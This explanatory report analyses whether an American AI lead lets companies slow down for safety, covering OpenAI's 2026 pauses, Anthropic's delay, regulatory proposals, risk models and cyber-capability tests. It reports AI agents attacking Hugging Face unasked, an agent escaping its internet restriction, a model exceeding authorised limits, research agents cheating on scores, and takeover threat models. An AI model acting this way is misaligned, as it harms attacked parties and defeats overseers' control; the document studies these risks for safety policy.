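OpenAI held back its work several times in 2026 after its systems misbehaved. In July, a large group of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

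In September, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. By the company's account, an agent in a training run had got past a restriction on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

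The immediate cause of each pause was a failure inside OpenAI. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, and it could not be sure that they wouldn't do so again. A company with no lead over China would have had much the same reasons to stop, though the American lead may have made the pauses easier to accept.

The pauses also show how little room OpenAI felt it had to slow down. In November it argued for common standards across the industry, partly because the September pause had hurt it competitively, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A seven-month national lead did not prevent that harm. If OpenAI lost ground, it was presumably to Anthropic and Google.

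### Calls to slow down

In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately moving slower at the frontier than one could, up to a full halt. According to the AI Futures Project, which quotes the letter, the signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. They wanted a way for countries to slow down together, and did not propose using the American lead. No company slowed down because of the letter.

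In September Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of progress. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which had sped up development since about the summer. The second was OpenAI's July incident, which he thought other companies should treat as their own. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned with human intentions, could take over computers across the internet.

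Anthropic immediately committed to only one step, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI promised the same. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the promise "has not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies have trade secrets and giving outsiders full access is expensive and awkward. Full access would not itself slow development, but it would let outsiders check whether a company had kept a promise to slow down.

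Amodei claimed that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work without them losing commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. The commercial claim is plausible if every American company slows down equally. Whether the United States would keep its lead depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how much China loses by having fewer new American models to learn from.

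### Anthropic's six-week delay

The year's clearest example of planned caution came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Anthropic wanted the model to be better protected against theft and better aligned with human intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the delay would be extended if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

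Anthropic described some of what it was doing with the time. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It had also begun to require that its most sensitive models run only on computers with tightly restricted access. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These are the company's own figures, but the work they describe goes beyond delay and counts as caution.

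Outsiders have little way to verify the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is satisfied. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October, five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. Tech Trenches still believes that something was delayed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway.

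At the time of the delay, Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to a METR estimate reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that doubled its speed but lost six weeks in a year would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as before. Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress, because it continued smaller research projects during the delay.

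Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors did not mind the delay or that it cost the company little. A major index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

The lead over China may have made Anthropic's delay possible. Amodei has said that two evenly matched countries would keep pushing ahead, so by his reasoning Anthropic would have found it harder to wait if China had been level. According to thezvi, he also argued that the American advantage was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The six-week delay was about a fifth of a seven-month lead. It is better evidence for the fourth premise than OpenAI's pauses are, because Anthropic chose to wait before anything had forced it to.

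Anthropic's lead over other American companies probably mattered more to how long it was willing to wait. It kept Mythos, its most capable model at the time, from general release between February and June 2026, when it had a lead of its own. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's later remark that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By comparison, a company in a closer race moved a training run by six weeks. Two cases don't establish a rule, and holding back a release is a smaller sacrifice than stopping training. But both cases fit the condition in Anthropic's scaling policy, which depends on the company's own lead.

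### Fourteen days

For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work are exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and says that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to build its successor.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a delay of 14 days per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, might lie between the start of full self-improvement and the capabilities that worry him, which would make the total delay 12 weeks.

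Repeated waits at a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is longer than the present lead over China. The delay would be that long only if research stopped during every wait. Researchers could keep working with older models, so both the delay and the time gained would be shorter. But the comparison suggests why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself and wants a law for the rest. A company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind its American rivals long before China caught up.

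### Agreement or law

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for common limits on 30 November. Under OpenAI's proposal, laboratories would agree on capability thresholds, and a developer could cross one only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. One of OpenAI's main reasons, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, is that a laboratory that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are doing the same.

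The proposal does not yet solve that problem. It leaves open where the first threshold would be, who would check that companies complied, and what would happen to any that didn't. OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI adds that OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

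Agreements between companies also face legal obstacles, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals to limit what they produce. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. He still wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, because legislation takes time.

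Amodei prefers to set the main limits by law. Under the principles he proposed in November, government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models. Officials could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if the risk was unacceptable, or if safety and security had not kept up with its capabilities. His earlier proposal covered only release, but a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one without the public knowing.

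Amodei also relies on persuasion by example. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that other companies become interested in the practice once a few candidates tell them so. The approach works best when Anthropic is in front, but he admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field. OpenAI quickly matched the promise of embedded evaluators, which supports his account, but that promise is easier to copy than a six-week delay.

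### Four ways to slow every company

In August the AI Futures Project set out four rules the federal government could impose on all American frontier companies. The government would begin with a temporary pause, then impose either compute quotas or an age limit on the models used in research, and eventually set a limit on risk.

The government could enforce a pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. They would keep earning money but have no chips left for training. The rule is simple enough to introduce with little preparation. However, companies could generate training data in advance and use it once the pause ended, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. Safety research would also have to stop unless regulators could distinguish it from capabilities research.

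Compute quotas would let some research continue. In the group's example, a company would use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish most of the code and results from the safety share, so a company that used it for capability research would be paying for work that also benefited its competitors. Inspectors would therefore not have to judge what counts as safety research.

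A company might keep its best methods out of published research, which would make safety work less relevant to its real models. It might also get customers to generate training data and send it back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying such data or training on what customers produce, and would start with a safety quota of only 5 per cent while regulators learned what worked. The group also worries that fixed quotas would gain the most time while models are still fairly weak, when extra months are less valuable.

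Gan's model gives a rough idea of whether the American lead could survive these quotas. If China has about a tenth of the leader's research compute, the leader must spend at least 5 per cent of its total compute on capability research to avoid being overtaken, which is exactly the share left in the example. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would add as much to capabilities as this capability research does, but companies would publish most of the safety work and China could use it too. If China pooled its chips, the minimum would rise to 25 per cent, and quotas this strict would eventually let China overtake the United States.

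An age limit would instead make companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it in their research. This is the same idea as Anthropic's 14-day wait, but about twenty times as long. The limit would slow progress most if AI was rapidly speeding up AI research, and hardly at all if it was not, so people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid might accept it. The public would also get new models before companies used them to build successors. Inspectors would have to decide when a model was helping with AI research, and companies could use exemptions for safety work to cheat.

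The AI Futures Project would ideally have the government regulate risk directly. Several outside groups, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate how likely a company's operations were to cause an existential catastrophe over a given period. The government would average their estimates and might require each company to keep its average below 1 per cent a month. A company could then move faster when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to withdraw a model it caught misbehaving.

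Such a system depends heavily on the people running it. Nobody can measure the risk directly, companies would press the assessors for low numbers, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Limiting risk month by month might also neglect research that takes years to pay off. A quota is cruder, but an official who let one company break it would be easier to catch. A pause or quotas therefore look more practical for a government that wants to use a lead of less than a year.

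### Spending the lead together

If companies A and B both stop for twelve weeks under a shared rule, neither loses its place to the other, as a company stopping alone could, and the country uses up to twelve weeks of its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could absorb this kind of slowdown without an agreement with China. Like the Institute for Progress, it argues that China would be about twice as far behind without American models to learn from, and a slowdown would give China fewer of them.

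According to ChinaTalk, limits on compute or on automated research would substantially reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back from the public would reduce the lead less, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. But it would not slow development if companies kept using those models internally. Delaying release and also banning the use of the new model to build its successor would gain more time for safety but give up more of the lead.

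The article also gives some evidence that leaders are already more patient than followers. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. But a developer may hold a model back to test it, to save chips or to get ahead on the next one, so a delay does not show that the company used the time for caution.

The AI Futures Project suggests that the government start with a trial in which companies spend 5 to 20 per cent of their compute on safety. Its members disagree about whether to slow down sharply now, but they agree on doing so once companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. If China came close to taking the lead during a slowdown, the United States could speed up again.

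The group assumes that the federal government would enforce the rules, but thinks that state governments or an agreement between companies might be able to enforce some of them. That could matter while the White House opposes a slowdown. California and New York already have laws on how the largest developers handle safety, though neither law limits how fast those developers may build their next model.

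## Whether the time gained makes the outcome safer

Whether a leader's decision to slow down makes the outcome safer depends on what people learn or fix in the extra months. It also depends on whose AI is dangerous, because a leader can use the time to make its own models safer but has far less influence over what its rival builds.

### A year's pause, with and without safety research

Gan uses the two-country model of catching up to explore how a 12-month pause by the leader would affect the chance of a catastrophic AI failure, or a loss of control over AI, in either country. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. The follower starts six months behind and never slows down.

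Danger comes from two sources in this model. Having a capable AI system in use carries some risk every month, and training a stronger one carries a further risk because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research reduces both. The danger in any month is

(h + kν)e^(−S),

where h is the monthly risk from the systems already in use, k is the risk from each unit of progress, ν is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If H is the sum of this danger over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

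In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates the leader's own risk when it has no rival. At full speed, H is 1.39, which gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the leader instead stops building stronger models for a year at the start, continues its usual safety research, and then resumes at its old pace, the extra knowledge cuts all later danger to 36 per cent of its former level, an H of 0.49. Running the existing models during that year adds about 0.02, bringing the total to 0.51 and the chance of catastrophe to 40 per cent. If the leader also moves the half of its compute that had been building stronger models into safety research, it learns about twice as fast, and the chance falls to 15 per cent.

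Adding the follower gives these results:

| What the leader does | Danger ends when one country finishes | Danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with the compute going to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Pauses for 12 months, with the compute going to safety research | 29% | 94% |

In the middle column, the work done during the pause matters much more than the pause itself. Pausing while serving customers lowers the risk by nine points, and pausing to do safety research lowers it by 51. Part of the nine-point drop also comes from progress on safety, because Gan assumes that half of the usual progress needs no compute of its own.

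### When the follower carries on

The middle column assumes that the first country to finish removes the danger from both, perhaps by using its new AI to defend against the other's. Gan calls this a substantive assumption rather than a result of the model. In the right-hand column, the follower keeps going until it also finishes, which removes almost all the benefit of the leader's pause.

The world avoids catastrophe only if it survives both countries' AI development, so the two chances of survival multiply. Racing gives a 25 per cent chance of surviving the leader's development, so if the chance of surviving both is 1 per cent, the chance of surviving the follower's must be about 4 per cent. Even if the leader's own AI were perfectly safe, the risk of catastrophe would still be about 96 per cent. A pause makes the risk slightly lower than that because the follower has less to copy, moves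 more slowly and has longer to do its own safety research.

The follower is so dangerous in this scenario because Gan assumes it learns about safety at only half the leader's usual rate. If it learned at the leader's usual rate, the pause with safety research would leave a 62 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 94 per cent. If it kept its slower rate but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the chance would be 47 per cent.

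When both countries race and the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk is still 94 per cent, the same as when the leader pauses without sharing. Pausing and sharing together lower it to 47 per cent. A racing leader has little safety knowledge to share before the most dangerous systems arrive, and a leader that pauses without sharing makes only its own models safer.

This is a good argument for publishing safety research, which the AI Futures Project would already require under its compute quotas. Publication would help only if Chinese developers used the methods. Some methods would also reveal how American models work, so a leader has to decide which results to publish.

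### How much weight the percentages can bear

These percentages illustrate how the assumptions interact and are not estimates of the risk from American or Chinese AI. The 75 per cent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which supposed that a regime of outside risk assessors could reduce it to around 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group offered both numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance and how hard AI would be to align.

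Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would reduce the 75 per cent to exactly 40 per cent. The model therefore shows what else would follow if the AI Futures Project's judgement were right, but it is not independent evidence for that judgement.

The original example is also quite loose. The AI Futures Project assumes that three companies each run an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month, which brings the total risk to 40 per cent after 17 months. If a year's delay stretched development from 18 months to 30, the total at that rate would reach about 60 per cent. To keep it at 40 per cent, each company would have to average a little under 0.6 per cent a month.

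Other forecasts put the risk much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates for comparable outcomes were 5 to 10 per cent. When Gan reruns the two-country model with a 25 per cent risk from the leader's own development, racing gives a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 80 per cent, so a pause can reduce the risk by far less.

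Ryan Greenblatt, who researches ways to control misaligned AI systems, is pessimistic about short leads. Responding to Amodei's January essay, he guessed that if Anthropic used a three-month lead to be careful, the chance of an AI takeover would still be about 20 per cent, even in a world otherwise favourable to Anthropic. He thought that two or three years spent well on safety would reduce the risk substantially, but he did not expect anyone to have that long. His guess implies that three months would not be enough, but how much they would help is unclear because he gave no figure for the same world without a lead.

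Greenblatt worried mainly that present safety methods would fail on systems vastly more capable than people, and that AI might reach that level quickly once it automated its own research. He accepted that a country with a compute lead could use as many chips for capabilities as its rival and devote the rest to safety, but he doubted that this would gain much time when it mattered most. The lag formula supports his doubt. A tenfold compute lead is worth about ten months at the current rate of progress, but only about one month if algorithms improve 25 times as fast as they do now.

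### Whether to wait early or late

The AI Futures Project wants the biggest slowdown to come towards the end of the period in which AI is automating its own research. Models are more dangerous by then, so rushing is riskier. They are also more useful for alignment research and for governing AI. The group therefore worries about fixed compute quotas, because most of the time they gain comes early.

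Without a rival, Gan finds that an earlier month is usually worth more. The value of a short pause is

mA − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the danger still ahead and w is the monthly danger from the model already in use. Knowledge gained at the start protects everything that follows, while waiting is cheap because the current model is fairly safe. With the usual amount of safety research, a pause stops being worthwhile about 16 months into the 18. By then the current model is itself dangerous, and new knowledge has less of the danger left to reduce.

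Better models might make later safety research more productive, as the AI Futures Project expects. If the research became three times as productive over the period, it would still be best to start a 12-month pause at once. If half of the early knowledge also became obsolete as models advanced, the best time to start would move to the tenth month, but waiting until then would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 30 per cent to 27.

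The case against slowing down late is stronger when the leader has a rival. In the two-country model, Gan tests two of the AI Futures Project's proposals, a monthly limit on risk and an age limit on the models used for research. Both slow the leader most when its models are most capable, which gives the follower time to catch up when its own models are dangerous too.

| Rule imposed on the leader | Leader's own risk with no rival | Risk with a racing follower |
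|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 80% |
| Monthly risk limit | 65% | 97% |
| Age limit on research models | 68% | 87% |

Both rules make the leader safer but increase the danger to the world as a whole. The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that the danger ends when one country finishes, so a slow leader also gives the follower more time to cause a catastrophe. A quota that left 5 per cent of compute for capability research and 25 per cent for safety would spread the delay over the whole period and reduce the risk to 41 per cent.

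The AI Futures Project concedes that if Chinese developers can easily steal or distil American models, spending more time at lower levels of capability may be better, because there is less to take. The two positions are also closer than "early" and "late" suggest, because Gan's scenario starts at roughly the point when the AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin.

The best date also depends on how quickly AI improves after that point. If the leader needed 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best time for it to pause alone would be nearly 15 months in, even with the follower racing. The chance of catastrophe would then be 49 per cent. A government would therefore need to watch how fast its companies were moving and how close China was before deciding when to use its one long pause.

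### Whether safety research can use the time

These scenarios depend on how much safety research achieves in a month, which nobody has measured. Gan asks how productive safety research would have to be to keep the danger below about 5 per cent a month without delaying AI by more than a year. By the end, safety knowledge would have to cut the danger from the most capable model 57-fold, which means halving it nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months with every chip working on safety, so the full reduction takes at least 17 months.

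That fits within 30 months, but the leader also has to develop the model in that time. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can stay within both limits. At 69 per cent, one policy that works is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow the original development path a year late. Compute would have quadrupled by then, so development would need an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. If there were no rival, the chance of catastrophe would be 8 per cent. However, customers would get no service for 30 months, which few companies could survive.

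If safety research achieved nothing, slowing AI development would make catastrophe more likely, because people would live with dangerous models for longer. In Gan's scenario, compute quotas that delayed development by a year would then raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and an age limit on research models would raise it by about 17.

There is some direct evidence that safety research can move quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct ten known faults in other models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. Two of the three researchers work at or through Anthropic, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on a small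 model for about half an hour at a time, and shared the results.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen partly by that test also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, allowing each up to eight hours. On the seven faults these people addressed, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people were paid $150.

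The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. Still, at these prices a laboratory with spare compute could examine far more ideas than its staff could.

In a trial closer to real development, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, correct the same ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

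If most safety work looked like this, even Anthropic's six-week delay would be long enough for much of it, and a compute lead would help directly by allowing more agents to run at once. But the agents could work quickly only because tests already existed for the faults they were correcting, and there may be no tests for new faults in more powerful models. Chen and colleagues also warn that harder faults may appear only after an AI system has been working for days, which would make each experiment take much longer. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

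The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. The researchers caught and excluded these cases, but point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, describes a more serious way for automated safety research to fail. Some important questions about alignment have no clear test, and people struggle to judge the answers. Even an honest AI system could therefore produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then build the next model wrongly believing they had made it safe. For a country with a limited lead, this could be worse than finding no solution, because a government that knew it had failed could at least keep waiting.

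The extra months are therefore most useful for slow work: running long experiments, looking for faults that nobody has tested for, and having people check what the agents produce. Once a test exists, extra chips can speed up the search for a remedy, but they help less with finding out whether the test measures the right thing.

### Warning before a capability spreads

A lead can also give people time to prepare for misuse. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), co-written by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, explains how a capability spreads as developers learn to get more out of each chip. More developers can afford any given level of capability, and every developer can reach a higher level for the same money. The largest investor therefore gets a new capability first, and by the time a smaller one can afford it, the largest has moved on to something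 more powerful.

A lead gives the leader early warning of what other developers' models will be able to do. If its new model turns out to be good at breaking into computers, software makers can start fixing their products before less careful developers have a similar model. The warning only helps if the leader looks for the capability and tells the people who can act on it.

By a rough calculation, if algorithms become three times as efficient each year and budgets stay the same, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the same capability about two years later, and one with a thousandth would take more than six years. In practice, followers also buy more chips and copy the leader's methods, so they get there much sooner.

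### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic, then in the lead, used such an interval in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite Anthropic's report that the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

The clearest sign that this helped defenders is that, according to Anthropic, the makers of Firefox fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its policy worked, and a count of bugs doesn't show how serious they were or how many of them attackers would have found. But fixing a browser before attackers have an equally good tool is what early warning is meant to allow.

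American competitors were not far behind. By July, OpenAI's agents had found a previously unknown flaw and used it to reach Hugging Face's systems, and in August Meta disclosed that its AI had hacked another company. These incidents show that within about four months Anthropic was no longer the only developer whose models could carry out serious attacks by themselves, though they don't show that either company's models matched Mythos Preview.

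China's Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and said that it would publish the model's parameters by 27 July. Woodward and Rogoyski give the detailed results of the British and American tests of its hacking skills:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the model took full control of a browser component, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
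| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so these figures compare the models' capabilities, not what an ordinary customer could have got them to do.

Project Glasswing therefore gave its partners at least three months before an open-weight model could sometimes complete an attack on a weakly defended network. They had longer for the most difficult kind of attack in the table, which Kimi K3 had not completed once by late July. Three months is a short time for a government to pass a law, but it was evidently long enough for one software maker to do a lot of repair work.

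Organisations have to install a software fix before it protects them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-run attacks so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They suggest that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A hospital that takes a year to update its computers gains little from three months of warning. Once a fix is public, attackers can also study it to find the flaw it repairs.

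Restricting access can hurt defenders too. In June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The order took the tools away from attackers and defenders alike, unlike Glasswing, which had given selected defenders a head start.

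Anthropic itself had the head start, over its American competitors as well as over China. The national lead mattered because no Chinese developer had a comparable model in April. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built one first, the Chinese government would have had first access and could have used the model to get further into critical American infrastructure. Chinese defenders might have been able to repair their own systems first, but American defenders would have had no warning.

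### Models that anyone can run

An open-weight release can end the leader's head start over every other group at once. A group with a thousandth of the leader's compute might need years to train a dangerous model, but it can download one in an afternoon and rent the chips to run it. It can also remove any safeguards the developer built in, and nobody can withdraw the copies.

Anthropic cites reasons to expect weak safeguards in many Chinese models. As of 2025, none of the 13 leading laboratories it mentions had disclosed testing whether its models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, failed to refuse requests about such weapons far more often than leading American models did. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but its account is consistent with the British and American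 institutes' finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

Open-weight models can also act in ways that their users did not intend. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot warns in its release notes that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits on its behaviour. Moonshot cannot make people follow that advice once they run the model on their own computers.

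A leader's caution therefore protects against some dangers more than others. For as long as the leader's own models are in use, careful training and testing reduce the risk that they escape control. Keeping a model from criminals helps only until they can get an equally capable one elsewhere, so the value of the delay depends on how many repairs defenders finish before then.

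## The strategic advantage a lead brings, and how rivals respond

A leader that uses its lead for safety gives up some power over its rivals. The amount depends on how valuable the lead was, and estimates range from a useful edge in research and trade to control of the world. Rivals will risk more to stop the leader if they think its lead is more valuable.

### What the chips buy apart from time

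A country with more chips can run more copies of its models at once. If each copy needs 30 chips, in line with the earlier estimate of a few dozen, three million chips can run 100,000 copies, and a follower with a tenth as many chips can run 10,000. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat a state's chips as a measure of how many AI agents it can put to work. They consider the effects of copying one capable AI researcher 10,000 times. At 30 chips a copy, that would take 300,000 chips, about half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025 and more than a quarter of what all Chinese companies owned.

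Extra copies help more with some work than with other work. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, ten times as many AI researchers would speed up research only about threefold. Searching software for familiar kinds of flaw is easier to divide up, so ten times as many copies should get through nearly ten times as much code. But extra copies don't make up for a lack of skill, and running more copies of Kimi K3 would probably not have let it complete the browser attacks it failed in the British and American tests.

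Anthropic expects the military benefits to come quickly. It argues that a government could deploy a new targeting or drone-coordination ability within weeks, and that AI would also speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. It reports that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Others expect a slower effect. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a historical study by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that a country can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength still depends mainly on manufacturing large numbers of weapons such as drones.

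Many of those weapons need little compute. Ukrainian forces run their models on small computers with about a fourteenth of the power of an H200 chip, according to Gupta and Reddie. A compute lead therefore probably helps more with hacking and research than with arming drones.

A lead in compute also affects which countries build on whose systems. Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by selling cheap, subsidised AI around the world and adopting it faster at home. Gupta and Reddie argue that American rules rationing compute by country would have pushed poorer countries into renting software and infrastructure from richer ones. A supplier can cut off customers who depend on it this way, as happened in June 2026 when allied governments lost access to Anthropic's best models.

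### When an advantage is decisive

An ordinary lead, which leaves the rival able to defend itself and catch up, could bring all of these benefits. A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a superiority great enough to allow "complete world domination". The idea is that very capable AI would speed up a country's economy and technology so much that no other country's armed forces could resist.

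*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for a decisive military advantage. First, superintelligence must bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. Second, it must be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, for example by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by shooting down every missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that the political scientist James Fearon doubts the second condition, because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts.

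Being slightly ahead might not be enough either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that, on a numbered scale of AI capability, level 30 might dominate level 15 but not level 29. The lag formula supports this, because if the compute ratio is fixed, faster progress shortens the lag without widening the gap in capability. The leader might reach superintelligence only a month before the follower, which would leave it a month to find the submarines and build the interceptors.

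The gap would widen if a compute lead compounded, though there was little sign of this by late 2026. Theft would close the gap, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that American companies can soon keep out a determined foreign government. The present seven-month lead is an ordinary advantage, and would become decisive only if it compounded strongly and security became much better.

### The same chips and the same months

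Chips that serve the armed forces or industry are not available for safety research. Suppose the leader with three million chips uses half of them to run 50,000 copies of its model for outside customers and the armed forces, while a follower that divides its chips in the same way runs 5,000. If the leader moves 900,000 of those chips to safety research, it has 20,000 copies left, which is four times the follower's number instead of ten times. It could take the chips from capability research instead and keep all its copies, but then its next model would arrive later.

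A country with a lead must also choose between using the time for safety and using it for strategic advantage. During three months of testing, companies can't use a model to write software, and intelligence agencies can't use it to break into foreign networks.

Some uses of compute serve both safety and strategic advantage. Project Glasswing made American software safer and harder for a foreign power to attack, and copies of an existing model can do safety research. Most uses don't serve both goals so well, so a government that wants as much advantage as possible from its chips will have few left for safety.

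The reply, which is essentially Parrack's argument for pacing, is that an advantage makes slowing down tolerable. The leader in the example still has four copies for every one of the follower's, so its government can tell voters and generals that they have given up little. A government level with its rival would be asking them to accept second place. This plausibly explains why a government might agree to slow down. However, President Trump rejected a slowdown despite the American lead in compute, so an advantage may make slowing down easier to accept without persuading a government to do it.

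### How a decisive lead could provoke an attack

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, and try to show that those assumptions make the race disastrous. They assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. The argument then runs as follows:

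1. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power has to treat a rival's project to build it as a threat to its existence.
2. It can try to steal the research. If it succeeds, it keeps pace and the leader gains nothing decisive.
3. If the leader's security is too good for that, it can only stop the project by force, and it has to do so before the project succeeds.
4. The leader avoids this only if its rival does not understand what is at stake, does not know how far the project has got, or believes that it can win the race itself.

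Katzke and Futerman don't find the exceptions reassuring. They argue that a rival that didn't understand the stakes wouldn't be racing, so there would be no reason to race against it. Secrecy would probably fail because a project of this size would be visible in its energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. A rival that expects to win must be very close behind, which leaves the leader no margin for safety.

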